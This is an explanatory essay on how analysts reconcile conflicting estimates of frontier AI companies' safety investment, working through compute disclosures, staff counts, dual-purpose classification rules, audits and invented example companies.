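# How analysts reconcile conflicting estimates of AI companies' investment in safety

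## What is being estimated, and why the figures disagree

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that keeps public data on the industry, names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the best resourced of them. These companies also pay people to find out how their models could do harm and to prevent it. Outside estimates of how much they invest in that work can differ by a factor of ten or more.

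The investment consists mostly of chips and people. Analysts measure compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, in chip-hours or in money. Research compute is the part that a company uses to develop and study models rather than to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. Most of what OpenAI spent on safety experiments that year must be in the other 90%, where outsiders cannot see it. Analysts count people in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety make one FTE.

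The safety share is the part of a company's staff, compute, spending or publications that goes to safety. These four shares can differ widely within the same company.

### Why outsiders want the number

One reason to estimate AI companies' investment in safety is to check what the companies claim about themselves. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted, Olson (2026) argues that the real measure of a company's commitment to safety is where it puts its money.

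Regulation is a newer reason to estimate safety investment. Several proposals for slowing AI development would move resources into safety research, and nobody can enforce a minimum share without a way to measure the current one. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum compute shares for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Gan's model compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In one scenario, where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers the chance to 51%. The model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that reduces later danger, so the result is not evidence that it does. The think tank Institute for Progress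 (IFP) proposes incentives that would apply if automated AI research crossed a risk threshold. These would push companies to shift resources either into spreading existing AI more widely or into making further automation safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company publish its whole compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check it.

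### Four kinds of evidence

A disclosure is a figure that a company publishes about itself. The company has the best access to the data, since it holds the invoices and can log which job ran on which chips. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 6% of its research compute had gone to safety work in one sample week in July, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants to give the public and governments a better view, and that outside evaluators with internal access will monitor such numbers. The usual problem with disclosures is selection, because the company chooses the definition, the week, when to publish and whether to publish at all. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares before it sells shares to the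 public, gave $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025 but no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

People without access to the companies' accounts count public evidence instead, such as staff profiles, job adverts, papers and blog posts. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four companies for Olson's column. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. Job titles and paper titles are only a loose guide to the work people do. "Member of technical staff", for example, can mean a safety researcher or a product engineer. Staff counts are probably too low, because some employees have no public profile. Publication counts probably overstate safety effort, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its capability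 research secret and fewer reasons to hide its safety research.

A budget reconstruction is an outside estimate of spending that an analyst builds from staff numbers, pay, chip counts and prices. Epoch AI is the most prominent public source. For chips, its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes converting every chip into equivalents of one standard model (Nvidia's H100), giving each uncertain input a probability distribution, sampling from the distributions, and reporting the median with a 90% interval. Multiplying uncertain inputs also multiplies their errors. If the number of safety staff and the cost per head could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of four.

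Anthropic's accounts provide a rare check on this method. Epoch AI used press reports of the company's own projections in December 2025 to infer total expenses of $9.7 billion for that year, and expected its figures to be close to the final ones. According to The Indian Express, the draft prospectus gave operating expenses of $12.65 billion, about 30% more. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since Epoch AI started from a loss before depreciation and similar charges. But the gap was in the company's total, which is the easiest number to get. Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staffing costs, and safety spending is much harder to isolate than staffing.

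Testimony is what current or former employees say in public, in court or anonymously to reporters. Employees know things that don't appear in invoices, such as whether managers turned down a team's request for chips, so testimony is especially important for assessing the 20% compute pledge that OpenAI made in 2023. But they usually see only one team's work over a year or two. Some leave with a grievance, and those who stay have careers and often shares to protect. Much testimony also contains no numbers. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026, wrote in a farewell note, quoted by Mint, of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. His note is evidence about priorities, but it can't credibly be converted into a percentage.

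### The target quantity

Before comparing these figures, an analyst has to establish what each one measures. The target quantity is exactly what an estimate should measure, and four choices define it.

Estimates depend partly on whose resources they count. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so the base could be the lab or the parent company. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, as Epoch AI points out, so "OpenAI's compute" means what OpenAI controls or uses, not what it owns. Staff counts have a similar problem, since they may or may not include contractors and fellows on temporary contracts.

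Estimates of safety investment can disagree because they measure different resources. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A team that reads model transcripts by hand could make up a tenth of a company's researchers and use almost none of its compute. Estimates of compute can also differ depending on whether they measure spending or calculations performed, since companies use their chips more efficiently in some kinds of work than in others.

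Some work is easy to classify as safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted. Definitions differ on dual-purpose work, which makes a model safer but also more capable or easier to sell. Dean and Larsen would classify any compute that improves capabilities at all as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety, which lowers the estimated safety share.

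Monitoring is another borderline case because analysts can count it as safety investment or as a running cost of risky systems. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), so the choice greatly changes the safety share of compute. In the example disclosure that Dean and Larsen invented to illustrate their scheme, monitoring for misuse takes 4% of all compute and research without capability benefits takes another 4%. An analyst who counts both as safety gets twice the share of one who counts only the research.

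Estimates can disagree because they cover different periods. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold per year. At that rate, a safety team with a constant compute budget would see its share of the total fall to a quarter of its former level within a year. Staff totals change too. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the company's public filing, as cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Dividing a count of safety staff from March by that number would combine figures from when the company was two different sizes.

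An invented company, Larkfield AI, shows how much the choices matter. In 2025 it used 100 million chip-hours, half for research and half for customers. This split is realistic, since Epoch AI gives roughly the same one for OpenAI in that year. Of the 50 million research chip-hours, 2 million went to pure safety work and 3 million to dual-purpose work. Larkfield has 1,000 full-time-equivalent staff, 70 of them on pure safety work. In the week before a big launch, when testing was heavy, pure safety work took 80,000 of 1 million research chip-hours.

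| Safety share | Resource and base | Work that counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All compute | Pure safety work | 2025 |
| 4% | Research compute | Pure safety work | 2025 |
| 10% | Research compute | Pure safety and dual-purpose work | 2025 |
| 7% | Staff, in FTE | Pure safety work | 2025 |
| 8% | Research compute | Pure safety work | One week before a launch |

A critic could write that Larkfield devotes 2% of its compute to safety, Larkfield could reply that the figure is 10%, and both would be correct. A reader who saw the two figures in separate newspaper articles would probably conclude that someone was lying.

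### Three causes of disagreement

The estimates for Larkfield, 2% and 10%, differ only because they measure different quantities. Neither is mistaken, so averaging them doesn't reduce any error, and the mean of 6% matches nothing in the table. The remedy is to restate one figure using the other's definition, or to report the two separately.

When estimates differ because of measurement errors, averaging them can help. Suppose four analysts each try to count Larkfield's 70 safety staff and arrive at 55, 66, 78 and 85. Their average is 71, closer to the truth than any single count. In general, if the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, the average of four equally good estimates has half the typical error of one. These conditions matter a lot because averaging does not remove errors that the estimates share. If all four analysts work from the same public profiles, they will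 all miss the employees without a profile, and averaging their counts will not correct the omission.

The remaining cause is false or strategic statements. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives among the risks of their own disclosure scheme. They also warn of "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people have a reason to improve it. This can happen without lying, because staff can describe borderline projects as safety work. Companies may also understate the figure, since investors may regard safety as a cost, and thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay for it. Averaging a true figure with a false one only halves the error. An audit, a document written for some other purpose, or a witness with nothing to gain is more helpful.

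Real disputes mix all three causes. When Olson asked the companies about the Glass.ai count, Anthropic replied that it was too low and that safety was "not siloed into one function". The two sides may define safety staff differently, or the search may have missed people both would include. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in a higher number. If the company had supplied its own count and definition, an analyst could have applied that definition to the Glass.ai list and seen how much the gap narrowed. Mint reports that Anthropic declined to give a figure, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributes.

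### Triangulation

Triangulation means estimating one quantity from several kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses. The word comes from surveying, where surveyors locate a distant point by taking bearings on it from two known positions.

Social scientists adopted the idea in stages. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske supplied the logic in a 1959 paper on the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several traits, each measured in several ways. Different methods' measurements of the same trait should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than one method's measurements of two different traits. Otherwise the method itself may be producing the pattern. This second test is useful for staff counts. If a search of public profiles finds unusually many safety staff, relative to firm size, at the same companies where it finds unusually many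 lawyers and salespeople, it is probably measuring who keeps a public profile.

In 1966 Campbell, Eugene Webb, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest published *Unobtrusive Measures*, which applied the word triangulation to measurement and argued for using physical and documentary traces as evidence. Their best-known example is the wear on museum floor tiles as a sign of which exhibits draw visitors. People who answer a questionnaire know they are being studied and may adjust their answers. Measuring tile wear avoids this problem, though it has others. A company's disclosure resembles the questionnaire, and a search of staff profiles is closer to the tiles. In *The Research Act* (1970), the sociologist Norman Denzin widened the term to cover the use of several data sources, investigators and theories as well as several methods. He preferred combining different methods to repeating variants of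 one, since the variants share its flaws.

The sources therefore need to be prone to different errors. A missing staff profile doesn't affect a company's chip logs, and a company's generous definition of safety doesn't affect an outsider's search of profiles, so the two are worth comparing. But they measure different things, so their figures can differ without either being wrong. At Larkfield, for example, safety accounts for 7% of staff and 4% of research compute.

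An analyst therefore starts by converting the figures to the same units. This makes duplicates much easier to spot, so the next step is to remove double counting, such as an employee who appears on two lists or one anonymous source behind two articles. The analyst then sets bounds, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows under stated assumptions. Setting bounds doesn't require judging which source is best, and it can rule out some estimates. The analyst may pool the remaining estimates, or combine them into a weighted average, only if they concern the same quantity. The result must be reported with its four choices, because without them Larkfield's 4% and 10% again seem to contradict each other.

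## Putting the figures into the same units

Most published figures on safety investment are shares of a total. Converting one share into the terms of another requires extra information, such as how much of a company's compute goes to research or what an hour on a chip costs, and that information is often less reliable than the published figure.

### Anthropic's compute disclosure

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and how it allocates compute. According to the compute measurement, safety received about 6% of research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July.

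Analysts need a rule for classifying work that serves both safety and capability. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability when it advanced both equally. Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason.

The word "equally" suggests that Anthropic sorted the rest of its dual-purpose work by main effect. A project that mostly made models safer but also made them slightly more capable would then count in full as safety. The 6% would therefore be lower than under a rule that counted evenly split work as safety, but higher than under a rule that excluded any work with a capability benefit.

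Anthropic describes the measurements as a snapshot and expects the numbers to change if AI companies coordinated on slowing down. The measurements also cover only one week, and a reader can't tell whether that week was typical or unusually heavy on safety work, like the pre-launch week at the invented company Larkfield.

Accounts of the disclosure also include a 12% figure, but they differ on what it measures. Infobae, Business Today and The Indian Express report it as safety's share of the compute used for research by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports it as the share of all research compute used for AI-driven research on any subject. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts safety monitoring at 6 to 12% of computing resources.

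If the 12% is the safety share of agent-run research, agents can have used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of half accounts for the entire 6%. If they used a quarter, agent-run research would supply 3 of the 6 percentage points, and the remaining research compute would have a safety share of only 4%. Under this reading, Anthropic's safety researchers would rely on agents more heavily than their colleagues do. If EconoTimes is right, the 12% contains no information about safety.

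Most of these outlets treat the 12% as a safety share, but they were all describing the same Anthropic post, so their agreement is weak evidence. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to research agents, and setting such a limit would require the number EconoTimes describes. Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its AI research doesn't help, since it measures work rather than compute and comes from August. Because the meaning of the 12% is unresolved, analysts should leave it out of their calculations. The accounts agree much better on the 6%.

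### A rule for dual-purpose work

Dean and Larsen's scheme, published in November 2026, would replace a company's one-off estimate with a regular ledger. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Jobs fall into four types: research, serving customers, internal use of models, and monitoring. A research job's entry also includes its code and datasets, and links to any jobs or agents it started. A customer job's entry records whether the company later trains on the results. The company then converts all the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimates how much compute sat idle.

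AI and human reviewers then classify the jobs, counting a job as capabilities compute if it has any capability benefit. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support this work.

The rule is strict because its purpose is to slow AI development. A companion proposal, *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026), explains that if a government caps capabilities compute, companies will have a reason to relabel capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather class harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the cap. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they reject it partly because companies should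 be free to use their remaining compute for safety.

They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a cap, since misclassifying a tiny job hardly affects the total, but less sense for measuring safety effort, some of which uses hardly any compute.

Larkfield shows how much the rule matters. Of its 50 million research chip-hours, 2 million went to pure safety work and 3 million to dual-purpose work. Suppose the 3 million are split evenly among work that mainly helps safety, work that helps both equally, and work that mainly helps capabilities.

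| Rule for dual-purpose work | Safety chip-hours | Safety share of research compute |
|---|---|---|
| All of it is capabilities (Dean and Larsen) | 2 million | 4% |
| Main effect decides, ties go to capabilities (apparently Anthropic) | 3 million | 6% |
| Half of every project is safety | 3.5 million | 7% |
| Main effect decides, ties go to safety | 4 million | 8% |
| All of it is safety | 5 million | 10% |

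To restate Anthropic's 6% under Dean and Larsen's rule, an analyst would need to know how much of it came from projects with some capability benefit. Without that, the analyst can say only that pure safety work took no more than about 6% of research compute that week. Counting all dual-purpose work as safety would raise the figure above 6% by an unknown amount.

Whether to count dual-purpose projects depends on the question. Analysts should exclude them when asking whether a company would do this work without a commercial motive, and include them at least in part when asking how much work is making models safer. Counting half of each project is arbitrary. Publishing pure safety work and dual-purpose work as separate lines is better because readers can then apply their own rule.

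Dean and Larsen's rule is also inexact. They define non-capabilities research as research with "minimal" capabilities externalities, meaning side benefits for capabilities, so research with small benefits of this kind still counts. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard, and say the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use it to hide work with large capability benefits. But it matters a lot when analysts are estimating a safety share of a few per cent.

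### One ledger, four safety shares

In full, the disclosure that Dean and Larsen invented as an illustration looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers (monitors that check for misuse) | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% |
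| Idle | 7% |

The caption in Dean and Larsen's repost describes the 2% as part of the 19%, but the entries add up to 100% only if the 2% is separate. The 2% counts as capabilities compute because it helps improve the next model. Including it brings the capabilities total to 66%.

Four people could read this ledger correctly and report four different safety shares:

| Reported share | What counts as safety | Base |
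|---|---|---|
| 4% | Non-capabilities research | All compute |
| 5.9% | Non-capabilities research | Research compute (68% of the total) |
| 8% | Non-capabilities research and classifiers | All compute |
| 8.6% | Non-capabilities research and classifiers | Compute in use (93% of the total) |

The 5.9% and Anthropic's 6% are both shares of research compute, but their closeness is meaningless because the 5.9% is for an invented company and dual-purpose work is counted differently in each figure.

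The choice of base also affects how large a change looks. In Dean and Larsen's other example, the company has moved compute out of capabilities research, which falls to 19% of all compute, while non-capabilities research rises to 11%. Non-capabilities research has nearly tripled as a share of all compute, but it has grown more than sixfold as a share of research compute, from 5.9% to 37%. Even if the company had added no safety research, the cut in capabilities research would have raised that share to 17%. Anyone tracking Anthropic's 6% over time will also need the total amount of research compute.

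Calling any of these a safety share also assumes that non-capabilities research is safety research. Dean and Larsen use the terms almost interchangeably, but each category includes work that the other doesn't. Westover and Sheffield would let companies exclude some narrow product development from capabilities, but product work such as designing a better billing page does nothing for safety. Dean and Larsen go further with internal use of models. They define safety compute there as whatever lacks significant capability benefits, which would include an accountant's use of the company's chatbot to check expense claims.

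Meanwhile, safety research that also improves capabilities is counted somewhere in the 64%, so the true safety share could be above or below the ledger's 4%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests reporting safety research as its own category, alongside AI research and serving customers. That would be more useful here, although the company would still need a rule for classifying dual-purpose work.

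### Could an audit see a share this small?

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic auditing procedure would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They don't specify in their summary what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of the total, the error could be larger than a 4% safety share, and the audit would be of little use. If it is a percentage of the share itself, the error would be small enough for the audit to be useful.

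If the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the entire non-capabilities research category. In the worst case, where all of the error falls on that category, its true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%. If the error is 6% of capabilities compute, it comes to 4 percentage points (6% of 66%), and the true share could be between zero and 8%. The audit would narrow the share to between 3.8% and 4.2% only if the error is 6% of non-capabilities research itself.

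The first two possibilities seem more likely, because Dean and Larsen designed the audit to catch hidden capabilities compute. Analysts can use an audit with a 6-point error to distinguish a company that devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities from one that devotes 20%, but not to distinguish a company that devotes 4% to safety from one that devotes 2%. The published safety share is also more likely to be too high than too low, because a company under a cap on capabilities compute gains by passing off capabilities work as safety.

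The scheme's use of random samples is better suited to small shares. Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in this category were really capabilities work, the chance that all 30 projects would be genuine is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Finding that all 30 are genuine would be good evidence that less than a tenth of the category was mislabelled. If the reported share is 4%, that is an error of at most 0.4 percentage points.

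Sampling works only if readers can recognise capabilities work from the company's own description of it. An auditor who could inspect the underlying code would be much more likely to recognise it. Sampling also can't find safety research that the company filed under capabilities, or compute that it rented elsewhere and left out of the ledger. Dean and Larsen are concerned about the omitted compute, and suggest that companies explicitly state in their disclosures that they have left none out. They also want the disclosures to appear where misreporting has consequences, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers and moving later to financial filings.

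### From people and chips to money

A safety share of staff and a safety share of compute can't be added together, but dollars can. The conversion is:

safety spending = (safety FTE × cost per FTE) + (safety compute × price)

Brindle AI, another invented company, has 5,000 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff who cost an average of $400,000 each, or $2 billion in total. It spends $10 billion on compute, of which 60%, or $6 billion, goes to research. Safety accounts for 3.4% of staff, which is 170 FTE costing $68 million, and 6% of research compute, which costs $360 million. Brindle therefore spends $428 million on safety, or 3.6% of its $12 billion in staff and compute costs.

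The 6% of research compute has become 3.6% of the company's costs. Safety spending can also be compared with other totals, such as research spending. If half of Brindle's staff costs were for research, its research spending would be $7 billion, and safety would account for 6.1% of that.

To find out which inputs deserve the most effort, an analyst can change one at a time and keep the others fixed.

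| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 6% | 3% to 12% | $248m to $788m |
| Research share of all compute | 60% | One third to 80% | $268m to $548m |
| Safety share of staff | 3.4% | 1.7% to 6.8% | $394m to $496m |
| Cost per safety FTE | $400,000 | $200,000 to $800,000 | $394m to $496m |

The safety share of research compute affects the result most. Compute makes up 84% of Brindle's safety spending, so even a twofold error in the number of safety staff matters less than a modest error in their compute. The share also depends more than any other input on how analysts count dual-purpose work. If Brindle's share ranged from 4% to 10% depending on the rule, as Larkfield's did, its safety spending would range from $308 million to $668 million, even with no counting errors.

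This ranking depends on the company. The combined 3.6% is an average of two shares, 3.4% of staff costs and 3.6% of compute costs, weighted by how much Brindle spends on each. At a company that spent mostly on people, the staff count would matter most. The weights can also change over time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, roughly the part spent on chips and other equipment rather than people. This share should rise as agents take over research tasks. A company that gave some of its safety researchers' work to agents could report fewer safety staff and more safety compute while the amount of safety work stayed the same. A total in money would then be easier to interpret than separate shares of staff and compute.

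The amount a company spends on safety can also move in the opposite direction to safety's share of its spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a company's compute spending tripled while the share going to safety halved, it would still spend 50% more on safety compute.

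### Rebuilding a compute bill from chips

Outsiders often have to reconstruct a real company's compute bill, which was given in Brindle's case. Epoch AI has done this for OpenAI in two ways, though it calls the results more tentative than its usual data. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, using the power needs of Nvidia's chips and assumptions about the mix OpenAI used. It also took the $16 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports, divided it by plausible prices per chip-hour, and reached a broadly similar amount.

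This check can overstate spending if an analyst uses the year-end chip stock instead of the year's average. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. If the stock grew at a steady rate to 1.7 million, it averaged about 900,000 over 2025. Running all year, those chips would supply 7.9 billion chip-hours, so the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent would imply a price of about $2 per hour. At that price, the year-end stock would give a bill of about $30 billion, nearly twice the reported figure.

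Confusing a year-end stock with a year's spending may also explain a mismatch in Anthropic's figures. According to Epoch AI, an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 70% of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's cloud bill for that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's spending may have climbed late in the year, in which case the capacity figure would include all the new chips, but the bill would cover them only briefly. The memo, which came from a competitor, may also have been wrong. Anthropic's draft prospectus lists $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, which is 46% of OpenAI's reported $16 billion, so the comparison of bills looks more reliable than the comparison of capacity.

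Changes in chip prices also distort comparisons between years. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A safety team that paid the going rate would appear to have had a 30% budget increase even if it used the same number of chip-hours. Prices also differ between contracts, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium to rent xAI's Colossus data centre. If safety experiments run on older, cheaper chips than the main training runs, applying the company's average price overstates their cost. Chip-hours are therefore the better unit for tracking one company over time, though money is better for adding compute to staff.

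### How much of the compute is for research

To convert Anthropic's 6% of research compute into a share of its total compute, an analyst needs to know what fraction of the total goes to research. Epoch AI estimated that roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research in 2025. If the same were true of Anthropic, 6% of its research compute would be about 3% of its total compute.

This conversion depends on which chips count as a company's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that are probably not in OpenAI's figures. OpenAI gets some of the revenue but doesn't control the chips, so Epoch AI considers it debatable whether they count as OpenAI's compute. Including them might add 25% to the company's total, and at most 50%. Because all of the added compute would be for serving customers, the research share would fall from 50% to 40%, or to 33% at the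 upper limit. A 6% safety share of research compute would then be 2.4% or 2% of all compute, instead of 3%. Epoch AI expects the same kind of addition to raise Anthropic's total by roughly 25%.

The research share and the cloud bill must also cover the same chips. OpenAI's $16 billion in cloud spending presumably excludes the chips that Microsoft runs for its own customers, so the matching research share is 50%, or $8 billion. An analyst who used the 33% share instead would get $5.3 billion, a third less for the same research.

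Anthropic's own figures allow a rough conversion to money. Epoch AI cites reports that the company's compute spending would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $460 million a week. If it was spending at the same rate in mid-July and half of the compute was for research, the 6% was worth about $14 million that week. The figure would be $11 million if the research share was 40%, and $17 million if it was 60%.

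Multiplying $14 million by 52 gives about $720 million a year, but this assumes that one week's safety share held all year and that the compute bill, which had just doubled in a quarter, stopped growing. It also leaves out safety researchers' pay, which an outsider can estimate only after working out how many there are.

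## Counting safety staff and safety papers from public traces

For Olson's column of 18 March 2026, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It put the four companies' combined workforce at more than 11,000, so safety staff made up about 3.4% of the total. Anthropic had 119 of the 373, and the other three companies had 254 between them. Mint's reprint of the column doesn't give separate figures for those three.

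### Who counted towards the 373

Olson turned to Glass.ai after the companies declined to give her staff numbers. The firm crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Her broad definition of that work includes aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from driving users into psychosis.

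Glass.ai also counted unclear cases in the companies' favor. It included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Bug bounty participants are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees. A fellow who stays for four months also counts as one person, but is only a third of an FTE over a year.

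Olson accepts that the search probably missed some relevant staff. The most likely omissions, besides people without a public profile, are recent hires who haven't updated their profiles and engineers on product teams who spend part of their week on safety.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but none offered its own figures. Anthropic said that safety was spread across its teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its employees work mainly on reducing AI risks. OpenAI described its safety teams as large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team working across the company. xAI didn't reply. At least as Olson quotes them, the companies that replied addressed only the people Glass.ai missed, not those it might have included by mistake. Companies have little reason to point out errors that make their safety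 staff look larger.

### Dividing by the number of employees

Published totals for Anthropic's staff differ a lot, even within a few months. An earlier Olson column, excerpted in the blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives about 2,000 for February 2026. *Anthropic* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart on the news site The Information, gives about 3,000 as of its last update on 18 May. The 119 safety staff are 6% of the February total and 4% of the May one.

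The choice also affects how Anthropic compares with its competitors. If Anthropic had 2,000 of the 11,000 employees, the other three companies had 254 safety staff among 9,000 people, or 2.8%, and Anthropic's share was about twice as high. If it had 3,000, the others' share was 3.2% and Anthropic's was only a quarter higher.

As with safety spending, the number of safety researchers can rise while their share of staff falls, because a growing company may be adding salespeople faster. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the companies' job openings in early March by type. Sales and related roles made up 31% of Anthropic's openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% of OpenAI's, up from 18%. Research made up only 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If Anthropic grew from 2,000 to 3,000 people and 12% of the newcomers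 were researchers, it would gain 120 researchers. Even if a third of them joined safety teams, raising the number of safety researchers from 119 to 159, their share of staff would fall from 6% to 5.3%. This is only an illustration, because one job advert can lead to ten hires or none.

Company structure distorts the comparison too. Google's sales organisation distributes the Gemini models, so Google DeepMind presumably needs few salespeople, and its safety share of staff will look higher than that of a company that sells its own products. xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data work such as labelling, which other AI companies mostly outsource, and each labeller it hires lowers its safety share. Dividing by research staff instead of all staff would better show how the companies split their research effort, but outsiders would then have to estimate the number of researchers as well.

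### Two narrower counts

About six months before Olson's column, Stephen McAleese tried to count everyone working on AI safety worldwide. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated 604 FTE in technical work at 67 active organisations, including universities, non-profits and government institutes, and another 500 FTE in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical total included 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, a combined 85, or 14%.

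McAleese's figure for Anthropic is a third of Glass.ai's. He included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, such as Google DeepMind's Mechanistic Interpretability Team. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". In comments on an earlier version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he explains that he used Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, to find organisations and then visited their websites himself. That version had a total of 620 before he removed a duplicate entry.

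That manual step matters because lists compiled with language models can contain made-up items. A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, found an entry with three apparently invented titles and a critique whose web address was a placeholder. But visiting a website can't settle how many people work on something, and a single number doesn't show how rough the estimate is. The survey's site gives ranges instead, such as 2 to 20 FTE on its page *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), which covers the use of weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

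Several readers thought McAleese's company figures were too small. One was surprised by the numbers for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese answered that he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications, and that he might be underestimating because both companies had grown quickly. He also conceded that staff who work on safety only some of the time could add up to a significant number. An FTE count should include them, so his numbers are closer to a count of full-time specialists. If 200 engineers at Anthropic each spent a fifth of their week on safety, they would add 40 FTE and double his figure for the company.

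Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were higher than in his 2022 version, and inferred that he was probably still undercounting by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the increase came from a change of method. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. In 2025 he used each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. This weakens the reader's inference, because much of the increase may not come from finding more people. The comment about Google DeepMind's team is better evidence of an undercount. If the team had at least 40 members, it was at least a third larger than McAleese estimated.

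An older count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI*, he told Goldman (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. AGI safety here means stopping a future AI system with human-level abilities or better from causing a catastrophe, and his count left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models. He also said that some former members of the disbanded Superalignment team had moved to other teams, where they could do similar work.

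Kokotajlo had been gone for four months by then, so he probably relied on friends at the company to learn about the latest departures. Goldman names eight people who had left, besides the team's leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Those eight account for more than half of the fall from 30 to 16, and outsiders can check that they left. The starting figure of 30 is harder to verify. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record on safety but gave no number. A year later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), which grades AI companies, advised OpenAI to rebuild its lost safety team capacity. This fits Kokotajlo's account, but the institute may have relied on the same press coverage.

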